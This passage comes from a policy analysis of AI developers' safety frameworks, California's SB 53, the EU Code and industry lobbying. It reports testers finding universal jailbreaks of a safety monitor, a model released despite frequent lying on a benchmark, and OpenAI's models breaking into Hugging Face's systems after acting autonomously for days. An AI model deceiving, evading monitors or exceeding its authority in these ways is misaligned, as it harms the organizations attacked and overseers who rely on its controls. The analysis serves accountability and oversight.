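| Draft ten days after the Seoul deadline | xAI 16% | 16% |

The frameworks from around the summit scored lower on average than the earlier ones. With three companies in one group and five in the other, a ranking at least this lopsided would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The gap could also have causes other than haste. Stelling and colleagues scored the versions in force in 2025, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all revised their first frameworks. Even so, Google DeepMind scored below G42 and Meta. G42 may have had an advantage because SaferAI had helped it write its framework.

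These scores measure documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. Companies outside the leading five had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that these companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

### Promises to the White House

Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring conduct by scoring 16 companies on their pledges to the US government. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledges' own words. A company earned a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

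The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024, a year after the first group.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Since the overall average was 53%, the other 27 indicators must have averaged about 57%. Four of those 27 concern marking AI-generated content: watermarks or similar marks for audio, the same for images, tools to detect a company's own output, and work on common standards.

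A company can easily show the public that it marks content, and may gain customers' trust by doing so. The three indicators for model weights cover cybersecurity, insider threats and limits on staff access, and publishing those details could help an attacker. A company that scored zero may therefore have had security measures but not disclosed them. The pledge was also a poor fit for several signatories, which largely do not develop models.

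The White House created no way to check what companies did, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to describe how they secure model weights, but it sets no minimum level of detail.

### Fuller frameworks, mixed grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers the period when developers prepared for SB 53 and EU enforcement. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The index found that the fuller frameworks of this period had "weak teeth".

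The grades for risk assessment are the most useful here, because they cover the tests a company carried out and not what it promised.

| Company | Safety framework | Risk assessment | Overall, summer 2026 | Overall, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ | D+ | D |
| xAI | D | D- | F | D |
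| Mistral AI | F | F | F | Not graded |

Compliance with the new rules on paper did not predict these grades well. xAI published a framework for SB 53 in December 2025, but its overall grade still fell from D to F. Mistral came last of the nine companies even though it had signed the whole EU Code, and Meta improved after refusing to sign. The overall grade also covers subjects that these laws barely address, such as military use, so xAI's lower grade does not prove that its safety testing got worse.

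The Future of Life Institute also takes a side in the debate. Its mission is to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its indicators include how a company engages with proposed safety rules and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and has public support. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy. The reviewers, not the institute, set the grades, but one of them founded Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Such views affect the risk assessment grades less than the overall grades.

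### When a launch tested the framework

OpenAI's framework affected the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive proof that the model had reached "High", the lower of its two thresholds for hacking ability, but applied the safeguards for that level because it could not rule out that the model had reached it. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, restricted suspicious accounts and asked some frequent users to verify their identity.

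Those safeguards had weaknesses. Testers spent 3,526 hours attacking one of the monitors and found six universal jailbreaks, ways to bypass it that worked on every test request. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI decided that its testers' jailbreaks did not justify stopping the launch, because it had other layers of protection. The framework led OpenAI to add safeguards but let the company judge whether they were good enough.

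Similarly, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Many frameworks call for this response, though some companies might have been equally cautious without a framework.

xAI provides the clearest counterexample. Its August 2025 framework barred the release of a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK benchmark. According to The Midas Project, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The framework had not made that exception clear enough to prevent the dispute, and the watchdog replied that loss of control is arguably a greater danger in models that act on their own. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in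 just under the limit at 49%.

No US law made xAI's limit binding in August 2025. SB 53 had been in effect for five weeks when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex.

### The first public test of SB 53

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. The dispute concerns one line of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which predates SB 53. The table lists each level of capability, the risk it creates and the safeguards it requires. For models with "High" hacking ability, these include protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", which should catch a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work.

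The safeguards column lists no further condition. According to the risk description in the next column, a model could escape OpenAI's controls if it had both hacking skill and long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long plan without human direction.

OpenAI relied on that second passage in its reply. It called the wording "ambiguous" in a note in the system card and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in indirect tests and that its own experts agreed.

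The literal text supports the Midas Project's reading, because the list of safeguards contains no exception for models without long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, also found the text unambiguous. But OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model that cannot carry out a long plan is less likely to escape from a well-guarded company.

But OpenAI's defence works only if the model lacked long-range autonomy, and the company admitted that it had no robust test for this. The system card also reports that US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours. That doesn't prove the model had long-range autonomy, because the framework's definition requires a model to complete something like a cyberattack without direction, but it does show how much depended on OpenAI's own judgement.

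OpenAI also conceded that its monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate for the report that the misalignment safeguards require, because it checked activity only after it happened. So if the Midas Project is right about the text, OpenAI would have difficulty showing that it complied in some other way.

OpenAI had time to avoid the problem. In its November 2025 *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* system card, it predicted that its models would soon reach the "High" threshold for hacking. It could have rewritten the passage in its framework then. Even after SB 53 took effect, it could have lawfully changed the framework if it explained why.

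OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

#### The same safeguard, five months later

The question came up again in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines*, Nolan (2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asking where the safeguards were now. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, so OpenAI could hardly repeat its February argument about autonomy. But by then OpenAI had a separate legal framework, so the promise Johnston cited was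 no longer directly enforceable in California.

Several experts also told Nolan that the models seemed to have reached "Critical", the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified strong enough safeguards. OpenAI did not directly answer whether they had. Johnston acknowledged that the wording was open to dispute, because the threshold mentions finding unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws in this attack may not have been severe enough.

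OpenAI did apply the threshold to Astra, the model on which it had paused some work in August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the "Critical" rating, the first the company had given any model, and said that Astra needed stronger safeguards. A voluntary promise seems to have influenced a costly decision, although the intrusion a few weeks earlier gave OpenAI ample reason to be careful anyway.

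Who carries out the framework is also disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Financial Times said OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment tests and close monitoring among the company's controls on internal deployment, which was the subject of the February complaint. The July intrusion exposed the danger directly, so it is more likely than the complaint to have prompted this attention to internal deployment.

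### Do enforceable promises become vaguer?

SB 53 gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises. A company that promises to keep dishonest answers below 50% has clearly failed if the rate is 72%, but one that promises "appropriate safety margins" can argue about what is appropriate. The OpenAI case shows this incentive, because the company's main defence was that its own text was unclear.

The law also has the opposite effect, because a company cannot quietly drop a promise in its legal framework. Revisions made before and after the law took effect offer some evidence of both.

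| Document | What changed or stood out | Bearing on the question |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, August 2025 | "Would" became "may"; a promise of outside testing of safeguards disappeared | Vaguer before SB 53 was law |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Safety cases "will be updated" became "may be updated"; named oversight councils disappeared | Vaguer a week before SB 53 was signed |
| Anthropic, December 2025 | Legal framework set risk tiers but, according to the Midas Project, no binding safeguards for them | Vaguer than its voluntary policy |
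| xAI, December 2025 | Framework for SB 53 contained numerical limits | Precise despite the new penalties |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Legal framework said risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life | Leaves room for discretion |
| xAI, June 2026 | Numerical limits disappeared | Vaguer after six months under SB 53 |

Stelling and colleagues identified the first two changes by comparing old and new versions line by line. Google DeepMind had also removed a numerical example (a doubling of the pace of progress) from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and allowed itself to consider how much risk a model added beyond its competitors' models. Neither company could be penalised under SB 53 yet. They may have anticipated a penalty or had the EU rules in mind, but competition and a wish for flexibility could equally explain the changes.

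Comparing two documents from the same company is a better test, because the company's general attitude to safety should affect both. The Midas Project considers Anthropic's legal framework much thinner than the voluntary policy it had at the time. The watchdog campaigns for stricter rules, but Stelling and colleagues made a similar judgement when they chose which document to score. They picked the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses "may" even for the timing of its basic risk assessments, whereas the company's voluntary framework specifies which safeguards a "High" model requires. At both companies, the document backed by penalties contains less that a regulator could enforce.

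There is less evidence that making promises enforceable protects them. SB 53 did not keep xAI's limit on dishonesty in place. Before the complaint became public, OpenAI explained in the system card how it interpreted the disputed safeguard, and the new law may have encouraged it to do so. By contrast, Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind had given no clear justification for weakening their promises in 2025. But Anthropic gave detailed reasons for dropping its voluntary promise to pause, so companies sometimes explain themselves without a legal duty.

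The Midas Project argues that a maximum penalty of $1 million does little to deter a company valued at $730 billion. If so, the penalty alone is also too small to explain why companies draft these documents cautiously. They probably worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit, and those that write one document for both California and the EU also have to consider the EU's much larger fines.

Critics disagree about the remedy. The Midas Project wants outside experts to set minimum standards, much as an independent US board writes the accounting rules that companies must follow. The policy analyst Dean Ball thinks the technology changes too fast for legislators to define best practices, and considers SB 53's flexibility a strength. Ball's argument is strongest for methods that nobody has yet worked out, such as safeguards against loss of control. It is weaker for internal audits and risk officers,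 which banks and nuclear operators have used for years and which most AI frameworks still lack.

### System cards after January 2026

SB 53 made a common practice compulsory by requiring transparency reports, but no one appears to have published a comparison of the number or length of system cards before and after the law took effect.

OpenAI's system cards suggest that its approach to safety changed little after SB 53 took effect. The company published a card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, before the law applied, and others for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and GPT-5.4 Thinking in March. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes an approach similar to that for earlier models in the series. Its main addition is a set of safeguards for "High" hacking ability in a general-purpose model. These follow from the model's capabilities and the company's own framework, and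 SB 53 does not set such a threshold.

SB 53 should matter more for launches that would otherwise have had no model card. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without one, even though its framework promised to share test results. After January 2026, a large developer that did the same with a model covered by the law would risk a penalty.

Google's launch of an updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3, on 12 February 2026 shows how a company might still avoid the duty. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. The company told The Midas Project that the earlier evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later said it had also run further safety tests.

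A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, which would mean the public used it for seven days before Google published an evaluation. If that is correct and SB 53 covered the model, the report was due on the day of the update. If Deep Think was only a better way of running Gemini 3 Pro, Google may not have had to publish a new report.

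## Did developers shape the laws and their dates?

SB 53 made little difference to some companies' system cards because legislators had based the law on documents that developers already published. Developers also lobbied over what the laws required and when they would take effect. Company documents therefore match the legal texts partly because the companies influenced the law.

### How far the laws copied existing practice

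California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's opening findings, which AGORA reproduces, that major developers had "already voluntarily established" the use and publication of safety frameworks as an industry best practice. They wanted a law because some developers' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. Senator Scott Wiener's office said in a press release that his bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" to create a level playing field.

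*SB 53* (2025), a September staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, includes a letter of support from Anthropic. The company wrote that the bill would formalize what it and many other developers, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already did. It also argued that without a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure work.

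An earlier July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows how company practice got into the bill. Staff quoted Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, both of which discussed capability thresholds. Wiener then agreed to make developers disclose their capability thresholds. In the same round of changes, he added a $100 million revenue threshold, a figure Anthropic had proposed nine days earlier.

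SB 53 also went beyond existing practice, for instance by requiring incident reports and setting penalties for developers that break their own frameworks. Brookings describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something the public can monitor and the state can enforce.

The safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice also overlap a great deal with companies' published frameworks, according to a 2025 comparison by University of Oxford researchers cited by CSIS. The main dispute was over outside evaluation. Industry argued that requiring it went beyond the AI Act, while Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final Code kept the requirement with exceptions, including one for providers that cannot find qualified evaluators.

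Developers had a large influence on the rules, but they were not the only source. CSIS calls the process "coevolution", because companies, academics and campaigners worked on several sets of rules at once. Bengio supported California's first frontier AI bill before he worked on the Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice-chair of the Code's transparency group and co-wrote the expert report that SB 53 draws on. The threshold of 10^26 operations came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

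### Which proposals survived

CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals, including six US state bills. The demanding bills failed or lost their strictest parts, while modest bills that matched industry practice became law.

| Proposed duty | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | In all nine |
| Be able to shut a model down completely | In California's vetoed SB 1047; absent from the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan |
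| Withhold a model that poses too high a risk | Removed from New York's RAISE Act before the final version |
| Hire an independent auditor or evaluator | Removed from SB 53 and the RAISE Act; kept in Illinois; still in Michigan's pending bill |

CSIS says the strictest duties were dropped largely because of industry opposition and concern that they were too burdensome. It also suggests that California's SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", since the New York and Massachusetts bills became more similar to it once its text was final.

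Company lobbying is a plausible cause of this pattern, but legislators may also have preferred duties that companies had already shown to be workable. Demanding provisions can survive, as Illinois's audit requirement did. But OpenAI backed the Illinois law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, so that case does not show legislators overruling every large developer.

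### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, Wiener's 2024 bill, would have regulated what developers did as well as what they published. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts to study the subject. Wiener based SB 53 partly on their report, and legislators narrowed the bill further before passing it.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 before September 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
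|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those with models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Those above 10^26 operations with revenue above $100 million | Those above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Full shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | Developer must disclose whether it can | No requirement |
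| Independent audits | Required | Required yearly from 2030 | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million |

SB 1047's penalties would have applied when a model caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If the computing power for a model cost $100 million, the developer could have paid up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a later one. The largest penalty under SB 53 is $1 million.

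#### Where the developers stood

| Developer | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cautious support after asking for amendments | Endorsed it before it passed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Not on the committee's lists; asked for another way to comply; welcomed it once signed |
| Google | Wrote to legislators in opposition | Not on the committee's lists |
| Meta | Wrote to legislators in opposition | Not on the committee's lists; called it "a positive step" once signed |
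| Microsoft | Wrote to legislators in opposition | Not on the committee's lists |
| xAI | Its owner, Elon Musk, supported the bill | Not on the committee's lists |

In 2024, the largest companies objected to SB 1047. The bill would have added legal obligations to the voluntary commitments on AI risk that Google, Meta and OpenAI had already made to the Biden administration (Fortune, 2024). The Markup (2024) describes the technology giants as vocal opponents and mentions lengthy letters from Meta, Microsoft and Google.

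OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener dated 21 August, *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), the company argued that the bill could slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that the United States needed federal rules instead. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision of the bill.

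Anthropic tried to change SB 1047. Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation* reports that Anthropic had said it would support the bill with some of the amendments that legislators then made. By 2025 it was working more closely with State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* calls Anthropic the first major developer to endorse SB 53 and quotes its co-founder Jack Clark, who was proud to have helped "bring industry to the table".

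R Street Institute's *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California’s AI safety bill* reports that the trade group Chamber of Progress and other groups also urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, even after it was amended.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53 a year later. SB 53's lighter duties and the weaker opposition from developers explain the change better than the objection in his veto message. He said there that SB 1047 could give the public false confidence, because smaller models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered, and trade groups had made a similar argument. SB 53 is open to the same objection, because it also covers only very large models and places most of its duties on the richest developers.

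The veto of SB 1047 also left California without a law on frontier models for another fifteen months, until January 2026. This gave the bill's opponents more time than companies gained from most of the later campaigns to postpone rules.

#### Who asked for the changes to SB 53?

Legislators made many of the September changes to address opponents' concerns, according to the committee's analysis. They dropped audits, cut the penalty, made risk assessments of internal use confidential, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

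The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it, and the Chamber of Progress opposed it outright. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) notes that CCIA and the Chamber of Progress count some of the large developers as members. A developer could therefore avoid taking a public position while its trade group opposed the bill.

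The trade groups did not get everything they wanted. They objected to a threshold based on a company's size, to quarterly summaries and to special whistleblower rules for one industry, but all three are in the final law. They also asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. The July version would have given companies 30 days for minor violations, but the final law has no correction period.

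On 11 August 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom proposing that California treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI would have qualified either way, because it had announced that it would sign the Code and had agreed to let the federal government evaluate its models.

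As Lehane worded the proposal, a developer would only have had to sign, whether or not it kept its promises. If California had agreed, OpenAI could have faced no penalties for its framework in California or the EU during the seven months before EU enforcement began.

The final law contains a much narrower version of this idea. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal rule on incident reporting in place of the state's own if the federal rule is at least as strict. A developer that chooses to follow the federal rule and then breaks it also violates SB 53. The July version had no such provision. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI praised its "critical path toward harmonization with the federal government". The company evidently valued the change, though others may have asked for it too.

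Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. The August letter does not oppose the bill by name, but its proposal would have removed most of the bill's effect on OpenAI.

### Campaigns to move the dates

The EU did not pause the AI Act, despite requests from 45 companies, including Mistral, in 2025 and from the group representing Apple, Google and Meta.

Companies then gained a delay to a different part of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. It moved the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027. It also moved the rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

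The companies' campaign may have contributed to the delay of the high-risk rules, but the Commission also had a practical reason for it, since the technical standards that companies needed were late. The delay did little for Mistral, Google or Meta as providers of general-purpose models, because the dates for those models stayed the same. It helped them more as sellers of AI to businesses covered by the high-risk rules.

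Colorado's AI Act, which covers AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, has a similar history. Legislators moved its start from February to the end of June 2026, and later postponed it again. Latham & Watkins add that California delayed its AI Transparency Act, which covers identifying AI-generated content and was due to start in January 2026.

There is no public evidence that any AI developer slowed its preparations because one of these dates moved. The high-risk rules and Colorado's act are poor tests, because neither requires the safety frameworks or system cards that developers publish. California's Transparency Act is a better test, because it applies directly to large providers of generative AI. OpenAI kept working on its watermarks, but the EU's rules on AI-generated content gave it a reason to do so regardless of what California did. Mistral's late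 training-data summary is weak evidence, because companies that had not publicly asked for a delay were late too.

In the United States, some companies also tried to stop state laws altogether. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote in the Guardian that some of the companies now asking for regulation had been pushing to overturn most state AI laws less than a year before August 2026. CSIS reports that Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on such laws in 2025 but dropped it. Anthropic and xAI published frameworks for SB 53 before it took effect, without waiting to see whether the federal government would block it.

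### OpenAI's proposals of 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law based on the state laws. The company calls this strategy "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules while Congress is deadlocked, and those rules eventually become the national standard.

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to CSIS, its section on frontier models would impose the same main duties as the state laws, and the draft would block state laws on AI development for three years. Developers would then have one set of rules, based largely on practices they had helped to establish. Lehane has since asked for more than the states require, including mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development.

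On 21 August OpenAI became the first major developer to seek changes to SB 53 when it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to protect their systems better throughout development. It used "serious incidents" to mean conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information, as OpenAI's own models had done to Hugging Face in July.

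OpenAI was asking California to close a gap that lobbying had helped to create, although the trade groups, not OpenAI, were on record as opponents. The July 2025 version of SB 53 required developers to report a loss of control that damaged property. The signed law requires a report only if the loss of control causes death or bodily injury, unless the incident falls into another reporting category. Committee staff listed the limit to actual harm among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. The July version would also have required a report the first time a model reached a danger threshold the developer had set, which would probably have covered Astra's "Critical" rating.

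#### Learning from incidents

The request supports the view that OpenAI learned from the intrusion. OpenAI named the stage of development at which its own controls had failed, when general praise for the law would have been enough for good publicity. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which sponsored SB 53, welcomed this and said the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers. He also found OpenAI's account of its support for SB 53 "a little funny", given how the company had behaved during the debate over the bill.

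A Google DeepMind employee told Business Insider that the breakouts were a wake-up call. The employee thought only the leading companies were in a position to slow down, and doubted that xAI would ever do so voluntarily. On this view, a company that wants to be more careful has a sincere reason to ask for a law, because without one, rivals would gain from its caution.

#### Raising rivals' costs

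Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could create a "moat" around established companies. Smaller developers would have to pay for more staff, monitoring technology and internal reviews. OpenAI had already spent heavily on new safeguards, so a legal requirement would cost it less than it would cost a rival that had not started. In his 2025 letter, Lehane himself argued that large companies can bear compliance costs more easily than start-ups.

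Any protection from competitors would be limited at first, because most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Unless California lowered that threshold, the cost would fall mainly on large rivals such as Google, Meta and xAI. The law would also do little about the competitors that worry Lehane most. He warned in August about open models, many of them Chinese, and had told Newsom a year earlier that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey US state laws.

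Pranav Dixit of Business Insider offers another cynical reading, that OpenAI is advertising how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then taking credit for slowing them down. The request also carried little immediate risk, because California's legislature was in the last days of its session.

Kimura thinks that OpenAI could gain an advantage and that the protections may still be necessary. The incident better explains what OpenAI asked for and when, since a year earlier the company had wanted California to defer to other regulators. The money it had already spent helps explain why it wanted a rule for everyone. When it made the request, OpenAI had not said whether it would monitor its models during training if California left the law unchanged.
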